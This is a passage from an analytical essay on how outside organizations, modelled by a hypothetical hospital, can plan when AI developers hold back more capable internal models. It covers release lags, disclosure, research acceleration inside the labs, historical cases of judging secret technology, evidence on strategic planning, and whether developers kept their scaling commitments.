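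The gain matters most for decisions that depend on what other people do with AI. The hospital wanted six months to recruit a team for emergency software repairs before any model could do 100-hour tasks. If it could watch internal models directly, it would start recruiting when they could do tasks of about 31 hours. If the doubling time then fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the hospital would have three months of warning, compared with about five weeks from a trigger based on public models. That is still too little time to recruit a team, but enough to hire an outside firm. But if reports came only every 90 days, the hospital could learn that models had reached 31 hours when the three months were almost over.

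The federal review gives officials at most 30 days, and the hospital learns nothing from it unless they share what they find. Even then, the hospital could cancel a subscription or take an old server offline within a month, but it couldn't recruit the team or redesign a building.

One reply is that a short warning can still help a hospital that has not yet made a long commitment. A hospital about to sign the five-year software contract would save $252,000 by choosing monthly terms if it learned in time that the cheaper rival tool was a year away. Waiting a month to sign, and renting the software at the monthly price in the meantime, costs an extra $3,000, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of getting such news during that month is above about 1.2 percent. The same news would save the hospital nothing if it came after signing.

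### Trade secrets, rivals and selected partners

Companies have legitimate reasons to object to disclosure. Benchmark scores could reveal a new training run long before the product is ready, and figures on computing could expose a company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that if one company reported a sudden shift toward automated research, its rivals might speed up theirs.

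Advocates of disclosure answer that companies can give sensitive details to auditors and regulators, publish some of them after a short delay, and replace exact computing figures with summaries. These precautions protect companies but make planning harder for outsiders. If a company published each score two months after first using a model, outsiders would gain about a month and a half of foresight instead of nearly three and a half. If the company told only regulators, outsiders might gain none.

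Dates of first use and broad statements about capabilities are easier to defend, because they reveal little about methods. Anthropic published both for Claude Mythos Preview before putting any such model on general sale, so at least one company has judged the risk acceptable. The worry about a race is harder to answer, because planners most want to know when someone has pulled ahead, and that news is also the most likely to alarm competitors. But competitors hire from one another and follow the same rumors, so they probably already know more than a hospital does, and publication would help the hospital more.

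Outsiders would also need some way to check what companies told them. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That risk is a weak safeguard if outsiders can't examine the models, and the researchers partly concede this when they call for stronger outside oversight. They cite a 2026 assessment in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

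Early access can also create inequality between outsiders. Programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use a powerful model to secure their software, can protect people who never see the model, because a partner that repairs a flaw repairs it for all its customers. But partners also learn about new capabilities before other outsiders do. Suppose the hospital's software vendor has tried an unreleased model and knows that the cheap rival tool is 13 months away, while the hospital, relying on an older trend, expects it in 43 months. The vendor offers the five-year contract, which looks like a bargain to the hospital, and the hospital pays $243,000 more than it would have on monthly terms.

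The companies could remove much of this advantage without giving everyone the model by publishing its test scores and the date of first use on the day the first partner gets access. Only the partners would be able to use the model, but the hospital would know before it signed that something better existed.

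## How far unreleased models run ahead, and whether outsiders can tell

Disclosure would do little to help planners anticipate AI capabilities if unreleased models were barely better than public ones, or if outsiders could work out the difference themselves. AI companies have published enough dates to show roughly how long they held some models back, and outside evaluators have estimated how fast one company's models were improving before release. This evidence is thin, and most of it is public only because the companies chose to share it.

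### Release lags on record

Developers seldom say when their staff first used a model. The table therefore measures each lag from the earliest date the developer has given, which may be the date of an announcement or the end of training.

| Model | Earliest date from the developer | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | Announced February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 8.7 months |
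| Claude, first version (Anthropic) | Trained in spring 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 10 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Finished training in August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Announced December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 3.8 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In internal use from February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class) | 3.5 months |

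The lags seem to be getting shorter, but these cases are too few and too different to establish a trend. OpenAI already had GPT-2 and o3 when it announced them, so the true lags were longer than the table shows. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview itself to the general public, and Claude Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Developers also have reasons to mention some delays and not others. OpenAI gave GPT-4's training date while describing months of safety testing, and Anthropic presented the first Claude's delay as restraint. A company that sells a model three weeks after finishing it has less reason to publish the dates.

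Even if lags have shortened, the hidden lead may not have shrunk. GPT-4's seven-month lag gives a twofold lead at METR's older doubling time of seven months. Mythos Preview's lag was half as long, but it gives almost the same lead, a factor of 1.9, at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

The record is less complete for newer models. OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra class of models by July 20, 2026, and it restricted them on August 7 after early evidence of critical hacking ability. It disclosed this on September 6, but did not say when staff had first used Astra for real work.

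Independent judgments of models can arrive later than the models do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. The lag for Mythos Preview was 105 days, so a hospital that waited for METR's verdict on a model might have been able to buy one like it first.

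### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale largely because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks. Some critics suspected that these abilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

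Anthropic's model was seven months ahead of the public trend, even though Anthropic announced it only six weeks after its staff began using it. A planner who had known the eventual release lag of 3.45 months, and had shifted the trend forward by that much, would still have underestimated the model by about three and a half months of progress. Most planners would therefore have made two errors of similar size, one because Anthropic had an unreleased model and one because that model was better than the trend implied.

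Epoch AI found that much of the disagreement about the model came from people testing different versions. An early internal checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much better. Several benchmarks could not show the difference because scores were already near the maximum. The date a model is first used internally is only a rough guide to when a capability appeared, because the developer may keep improving the model afterwards.

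The seven-month figure mostly concerns exploit development, or turning a known flaw into an attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so they may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

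Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in finding flaws may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Exploit development is more pressing for the hospital. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers know where the flaw was, and a model that writes exploits quickly leaves the hospital less time to install the patch.

### What Anthropic's pause does to the lag

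On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. During the pause, Anthropic's internal models can keep improving while its best public model stays the same, so the public model falls another month behind the internal ones each month.

The hospital can still buy from other companies, which limits the effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table assumes that the best rival is three months behind Anthropic, that the rival's release lag is also 3.45 months, and that capability doubles every 3.6 months throughout.

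| Months since the pause began | Anthropic's internal lead over its own public models | Its internal lead over anyone's public models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 6 | 6.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 12 | 20 times | 3.5 times |

After three months, the rival's newest release is as good as Anthropic's last one, and from then on the best model buyers can get is the rival's. If the rival started level with Anthropic, as the latest Epoch Capabilities Index scores suggest, the pause would not delay buyers' access to better models at all. If every leading company paused, rival releases would no longer limit the pause's effect on buyers, and the last column would match the middle one.

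Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If the delay pushed back every later internal model by six weeks, it would reduce the internal lead by a factor of about 1.3. The effect is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

Because Anthropic announced the pause, outsiders know that its public models are falling further behind its internal ones. They could still mistake the jump in capability when the pause ends for a sudden acceleration in research. After six months without a release, Anthropic's next public model could be more than three times as capable as its last, even if research had continued at the same pace.

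### How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

If AI speeds up AI research, internal models can pull further ahead of released ones even when companies release models as quickly as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices.

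OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out on November 18. Its main result, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), was that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. The OpenAI report gives the March figure as 23 percent, so the rate had doubled in about seven months. It also reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for running finished models.

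These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. If researchers keep the hardest problems for themselves, 46 percent overstates how much of their work AI could do. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rise from 23 percent understates the improvement. The figure also doesn't mean that research goes 46 percent faster. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and experiments need computing power. High-level planning was still a very small part of what agents did, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

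OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on research tasks roughly three hours long, about a ninth of METR's 27-hour figure for public models. This fits the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work. Unreleased models can therefore be better than public ones and still perform worse on work inside the company than public tests imply.

Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration changed a good deal during 2026. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores over time, one before a chosen break and one after. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the break fell. After interviewing the people behind the improvement, Anthropic concluded that it came from human research done without much help from AI. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they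 would be without AI. Even so, Anthropic estimated that AI was less than doubling the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the survey mostly captured impressions. It called the evidence on acceleration extremely limited and asked Anthropic to publish its calculations or let outsiders review them privately. METR (2026) similarly found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey with coarse questions.

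Others worked from the little that Anthropic had made public, such as the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues at METR disputed, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result depends on how much coding matters to research. In a simple model where coding has weight *s* in producing research and everything else stays fixed, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^*s*, which is 2 if *s* is one third and about 2.8 if *s* is one half. Kwa also assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but AI-written code may not be.

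METR then examined Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, from August to October. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team studied scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as mainly the product of human research.

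METR's finding is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier calculation, which implied that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive before AI alone could double the pace. Either productivity rose enormously in half a year or the calculation was too pessimistic. The second seems more likely, since even the code count had risen only eightfold.

METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. A hospital can buy from any of these companies, so the lower figure may be more useful to it.

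### Whether the public models showed it

Before METR's report, an outsider could reasonably have believed that AI capabilities had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged pace. Mowshowitz, who had long suspected an acceleration, accepts that the public models alone were consistent with this, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule it out. Adding those scores changed the shape of the curve, though it raised one estimate of the acceleration only from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

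Whether progress jumped once or is now running faster matters more to a planner than the small change in the estimate. After a single jump, the next 12 months bring 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress is running 1.9 times as fast, they bring almost 23 months' worth, or about 17 with METR's lower figure of 1.4.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much an outsider could work out about the cause of the Mythos Preview jump. Anthropic might have used more computing power than usual, in which case later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. A leak supported this explanation by describing a new tier of models, Capybara, as larger and smarter than Anthropic's Opus models. But the essay reports finding no reliable estimates of the computing power behind recent models. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to its internal tests, which would make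 the jump look larger than it was. Anthropic could check both explanations using information the public did not have.

Informed outsiders often guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their surprise puzzled Mowshowitz, because the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Believing the companies would have worked well here, but it is risky as a general policy because companies that sell AI benefit when people think it is improving quickly.

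In at least one case, Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Readers of the public version could tell the direction and approximate size of the speedup, but not how close to 2 Anthropic thought it was.

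### What earlier observers inferred from indirect signs

People have tried to judge secret technology from outside before. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, then an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the American journals and that the field's leading physicists had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

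He was right about the work but could not have known how far it had progressed. The first nuclear reactor did not run until that December. He could infer that the work existed because physicists had published freely until 1940, so their silence stood out. AI companies have withheld many of their methods for years, so outsiders can learn little from one more unpublished result. The nearest equivalent today is a deletion that readers know about, such as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report. Those cuts suggest that Anthropic has methods or results its rivals would find useful, but outsiders can't judge from them how useful.

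American officials made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile before the United States had a working one, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many his factories could make. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within about four years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. The earlier analysts had used Soviet industry's production capacity to predict how many missiles it would build.

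An outsider who infers how good a company's hidden models are from the number of chips it has could make the same error. Satellites settled the missile question by photographing launch sites, which showed the capability itself. Photographs may not settle the question for AI, because a photograph of a data center shows the equipment but not the model.

British cryptographers made a major secret discovery that left no visible trace. James Ellis, at the intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American researchers published the general idea in 1976 and an essentially identical method in 1977, about four years after Cocks. The public credited them with both until GCHQ revealed its work in 1997. The work took a few mathematicians and very little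 equipment, so outsiders had nothing to count. An improvement in AI algorithms could be just as hard to see at first, although a company usually needs a lot of computing power to test one at scale.

These cases cannot show how often outsiders succeed. Historians know about Flyorov because his guess was right, and about GCHQ's work because the agency eventually disclosed it. The cases do suggest that outsiders can notice a large effort more easily than they can judge its results, and that they may miss a discovery if it takes only a few people.

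### Inputs and capability

Most of the signs available today reveal what companies put into AI, or what customers do with public models.

| Sign | What it mainly reveals | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Inputs: how much computing power companies have bought | The same chips can serve customers or run research |
| Satellite pictures of data centers | Inputs: size, construction progress and, from cooling equipment, roughly how much power a site can use | A building looks the same whichever model it runs |
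| Hiring | Inputs: which skills a company wants | A fall in hiring could mean automation or a tight budget |
| Revenue | Demand for public models | One company's growth can look like a change across the industry |
| Leaks | Sometimes capability | Outsiders can rarely check them |
| Prediction markets | What traders expect from coming releases | Prices may contain little inside knowledge |

OpenAI's experience in August shows that total computing use can reveal little about which models a company is using. In the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra models, the computing power assigned to them fell by 59 percent in the training work the company analyzed. Researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by running other models on the chips. Anyone measuring the site's power use that week would have seen almost no change, even though OpenAI had moved much of this work off its most advanced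 models.

The combined revenue of two companies can grow faster each year even if neither company speeds up, because the faster-growing one becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose one company has sales of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has sales of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined sales rise 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the same effect could explain at least part of that increase.

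Leaks can give more direct evidence of capability. The Capybara leak described an unreleased tier of models as smarter than anything Anthropic was selling, which turned out to be true of Mythos Preview. But a true leak may look the same as a false one on the day it appears, and several newspapers repeating the same leak provide no more evidence than one newspaper does.

Prediction markets let people bet on questions such as which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. If employees trade on what they know, or tell people who do, prices can reveal some of it to the public. But a hospital watching the market could not tell an informed bet from a lucky one, and companies have good reason to forbid such trading. Markets also need outcomes that everyone can check, so the questions are mostly about public rankings and release dates, not the capabilities of models that developers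 keep internal.

A planner can judge any sign by asking how much more likely it would be if progress had sped up than if it had not. New data centers are likely in both cases, so they should hardly change the estimate. A detailed leak about an unusually strong model might be twice as likely if progress had sped up. If the hospital had put the chance of fast progress at 10 percent, or odds of one to nine, the leak would double the odds to two to nine, or a chance of 18 percent. Fast progress would still be unlikely, but with the payoffs the hospital expects from its records department, that chance is just high enough to make building in stages better than building in full.

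## How plans made under fast technological change have turned out

The plans seem sensible for an imaginary hospital with invented payoffs. Researchers have spent decades studying whether real organizations that plan do better than those that don't. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar and prominent critic of formal planning, argued in 1994 that planning differs from strategic thinking and need not lead to it. Other critics think formal plans make organizations slow to respond when conditions change. If they are right, fast AI progress might be a reason to plan less.

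### Whether organizations that plan do better

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) gives the critics little support. The paper is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It started with 919 journal articles that mentioned strategic planning and kept 31 that measured both planning and performance, with an average sample of 278 organizations. The pooled correlation between planning and performance was 0.229, with a 95 percent interval of 0.19 to 0.27. If both followed a bell curve, about 57 percent of the organizations that planned more than most would also perform better than most, compared with 43 percent of the rest.

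A correlation cannot show that planning caused the better results, since a successful organization can more easily afford planners. Most of the studies also measured planning and performance from a single source, usually one survey, and a manager who is pleased with an organization may rate both highly. Correlations were about 0.16 lower in studies that used separate sources. Journals may also have preferred to publish positive findings, but the two statistical tests for this gave conflicting results.

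The benefit of planning depends on what the organization wants from it. For formal planning in private American firms, measured from a single source, the analysis predicts a correlation of 0.42 with effectiveness (whether the firm achieves its goals) but only 0.06 with efficiency. This gives a hospital that plans mainly to cut costs little reason to expect planning to help.

George and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical support for the criticism that planning makes organizations inflexible. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion because they did not compare stable markets with turbulent ones. Planning could help on average and still harm the few organizations whose circumstances change fastest.

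Other meta-analyses have found positive correlations between planning and performance. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations and extensive measurement problems. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, used 183 samples and corrected for measurement error. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), their results clearly show that planning is still worthwhile in turbulent times. The effect was stable over the years, but this supports that conclusion only if the later years were more turbulent for the firms studied. The effect also varied with context and was larger for manufacturers than for other firms.

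### Oil companies and computer makers

Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, examined planning at the major oil companies, whose market had become much less predictable since the 1970s. The companies still made plans, but the plans covered fewer years and specified less. Head offices set performance targets and broad guidelines, and business units worked out their own strategies within them. Grant judged that these systems helped the companies adapt but produced little innovation.

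All these companies planned, so the study cannot show how they would have done without planning. They were also among the largest in their industry, so the sample probably included no firm ruined by a bad plan.

Makers of small computers in the 1980s faced faster technical change. Eisenhardt studied eight of them in 1984 and 1985 for *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or change strategy. The firms' names in the table are pseudonyms.

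| Firm | Months to decide | Sales trend, 1983–84 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 for each of two decisions | Up | Sales rose 50 percent |
| Forefront | 2 | Up | Sales tripled |
| Zap | 3 | Up | Sales rose 50 percent |
| Promise | 4 | Up | Sales rose 500 percent |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | Flat | Sales rose 50 percent under a new chief executive |
| Neutron | 12 | Flat | Bankrupt |
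| Alpha | 12 | Down | Sales fell 1 percent, but the firm became profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | Flat | Sales fell 30 percent |

Managers at the four faster firms used more information than those at the slower ones, but it was about the present. They followed orders, cash, inventory, engineering progress and competitors' moves, often daily or weekly. Omicron's managers, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Forefront's head of finance said that a company with long development times "can't know how things will evolve" and could only watch the outside world and adjust.

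The faster firms also compared several options at once. When Zap was running short of cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares. After its preferred partner withdrew, Zap quickly made a deal with its second choice. Presidential pursued a single product option for nine months, and when that option collapsed, the firm needed another five months to find a replacement.

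Eisenhardt concludes that faster decisions are associated with better performance but calls the evidence "tenuous". Sales were already rising at all four fast firms and at none of the slow ones, so success may have made decisions easier. She also drew her conclusions from the same eight firms she used to illustrate them, so a proper test would need new firms. Omicron allows a rough before-and-after comparison because its sales recovered after a new chief executive sped up decisions, but he made other changes too.

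If speed does help, outsiders can gain more by deciding faster than by learning the laboratories' secrets. A hospital that cut the time it takes to choose software from 12 months to three would act nine months sooner. It would gain only about three and a half months by learning about every internal model on the day of its first use. The fast firms got much of their information from their own operations, and the hospital could get its count of minutes per record the same way.

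### What scenarios do to experts' judgment

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014) tested whether scenario planning changes experts' judgments, since it is hard to tell whether it improves results. They ran workshops at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal agency, all in the United States. Experts judged possible investments for the next 30 years, such as highways and rail lines. They did this a few days before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after seeing how groups with other scenarios had judged the same projects.

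Experts changed 55 percent of their judgments during the first workshop and 69 percent during the second, including changes in how sure they were. Their overall confidence hardly changed, averaging 81 percent both before and after the second workshop. Scenarios had lowered students' confidence in one earlier experiment and raised it in another.

Experts who considered a single scenario tended to shift toward projects that suited it. In the second workshop, when experts changed their minds about a project their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favorable 63 percent of the time. When the group had found the project wasteful, they became less favorable 69 percent of the time. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organization, so an expert's scenario was no more likely to come true than anyone else's. A hospital board that read only *AI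 2027* might be swayed in the same way, so it should also read a scenario in which AI advances slowly.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. In it, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside without naming any. The least flexible strategy's share of choices fell from 65 to 50 percent, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 percent.

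The study had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Some experts might have changed their minds after any full day of discussion with colleagues. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, which may have suggested what the organizers hoped to see. The statistical test treated 351 pairs of answers from 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears.

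More flexible choices are not always better. Suppose a workshop persuaded 15 of every 100 hospitals to build their records departments in stages instead of in full. With the payoffs used earlier and chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent for slow, trend and fast progress, building in stages is worth $0.4 million more, so hospitals would gain an average of $60,000 across all 100. With chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, building in stages is worth $0.7 million less, so they would lose an average of $105,000.

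### Visible change and surviving firms

The firms in these studies could see most of the rapid change they faced. An oil company could check the price of oil every day, and a computer maker could buy a rival's machine and take it apart. A rival's next product or an oil minister's intentions might be secret, but firms could respond to most changes once these reached the market, and competitors did not usually use a secret product to speed up the design of the next one. The studies are therefore a better guide to decisions an organization can make at its own pace, such as when to introduce note-drafting software, than to decisions that depend on what attackers can do with a model nobody else has seen.

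Surviving firms are also easier to study than failed ones, which can make risky plans look better than they are. Imagine that 100 firms stake everything on one forecast of AI progress. Forty are right and earn $10 million each, while 60 lose $10 million each and close. Another 100 firms stay flexible, and 90 of them earn $4 million each while ten lose $10 million each and close. A researcher who surveys only the survivors finds that the firms that bet on a forecast earn two and a half times as much as the flexible ones. With the failed firms included, the firms that bet on a forecast lost an average of $2 million each, and the flexible firms gained an average of $2.6 million.

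Eisenhardt's study is less open to this objection because she followed Neutron into bankruptcy. The direction of the bias in the pooled studies is unclear. Careful planning might have saved some weak firms that would otherwise have disappeared from the samples, which would make planning look less useful than it is.

### What organizations say about planning for AI

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that most organizations expect AI to change their work but have not finished planning for it. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries and interviewed 35. Eleven percent said they had built AI's expected effects into workforce and financial plans throughout their organizations (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*). Another 35 percent had done so for some functions or locations, 34 percent were discussing AI's effects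 but had not changed their plans, and 13 percent were not yet assessing them.

The same leaders had fairly definite expectations for the next two years. Nearly 70 percent expected redesigning jobs or workflows to be among their most significant AI-related workforce actions. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to reduce full-time employment slightly, 8 percent expected a significant reduction, and 5 percent expected an increase. Only 17 percent thought it was too early to estimate the effect on headcount.

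These answers describe intentions and leaders' views of their own organizations. A company might call AI "fully integrated" because it budgets for software licenses, or because it has redesigned every department. It could also have a detailed plan that assumes AI will stay as it is today, the blind spot Mollick described in 2024. To find out what companies do, a researcher would have to compare their plans with their later hiring.

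Leaders also worry about planning badly. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives to rank emerging risks for the third quarter of 2026. Four of the top five concerned AI, according to *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Rank | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI finding weaknesses in software |
| 2 | Disruption of energy supplies by geopolitical conflict |
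| 3 | AI strategy miscalculation (new) |
| 4 | Losing business to competitors that use AI (new) |
| 5 | A workforce unprepared for AI |

Gartner defines AI strategy miscalculation as making major decisions based on benefits that arrive late, fall short or prove less valuable than expected. This definition covers only excessive optimism, and a company that expected too little of AI would be more likely to suffer the fourth risk. The ranking suggests that leaders fear both errors. That is reasonable, because forecasters have underestimated what models can do, while many organizations have struggled to profit from them. In a separate 2026 Gartner survey of chief financial officers, only 17 percent said that more than half of their AI projects had produced measurable revenue growth or savings.

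Despite the fear of miscalculation, 64 percent of board members in another Gartner survey said organizations should take greater technology risk to deliver value to shareholders. A different group had ranked the risks, and neither group's answers show how much money their companies have committed.

Amy Webb, who runs the consulting firm Future Today Strategy Group, gave a less flattering account of large companies. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'*, she thinks they are spending heavily on pilots without a strategy. Some of these projects end up with no owner and never do anything. Webb advises companies to be flexible, but she had not yet seen large ones build the means to do it. Her remarks are weaker evidence than a representative sample would be, because she sells strategy advice and was drawing on experience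 with clients and acquaintances. But she was describing spending, which the surveys largely leave out.

A pilot creates option value only if the organization knows what result would make it buy or drop the product. A hospital that runs ten pilots without knowing this may learn a good deal and still not decide whether to buy.

### Stripe and the Singularity

In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on January 1 "and we have since been operating on that basis". The term refers to a hypothetical point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* (Estrada, 2026) reports the figures Stripe offered in support. New customer sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year, the largest increase in the company's history. The median business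 that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

Estrada notes that these figures do not show how much of the growth AI caused. Stripe might have won customers from competitors or attracted a different mix of businesses. It earns money from payments, so its founders have an interest in telling investors that a boom in new companies has begun. Still, Stripe was using current data from its own business as a signpost, much as the fast computer makers did, and did not need to know what the laboratories were building.

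Stripe's actions seem more ordinary than its announcement. It is preparing for customers' AI agents to start purchases for them, which would be useful even if AI progress slowed. If change had become too fast for people to follow, a company could hardly choose which product to develop for next year. "Operating on that basis" seems to mean that Stripe expects rapid growth in automated commerce and is investing accordingly. Outsiders could judge the statement better if Stripe listed what it had stopped doing or which long-term commitments it had refused.

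### Whether AI developers kept their own triggers

Adaptive plans also depend on people doing what they said they would when the plan's conditions are met. AI developers provide an unusually public test of this because several published if-then commitments and then built models that approached the conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

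Anthropic had similarly promised, in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. One trigger for stronger protections was a model's ability to substantially help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. A trigger should work this way when the evidence is unclear, without waiting for proof.

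About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, leaving out some threats from its own employees. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster and safety researcher, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. A narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had made the change long before the requirement applied.

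In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger revision, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The company argued that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a developer could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. The new policy relied more on published risk reports and safety goals. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

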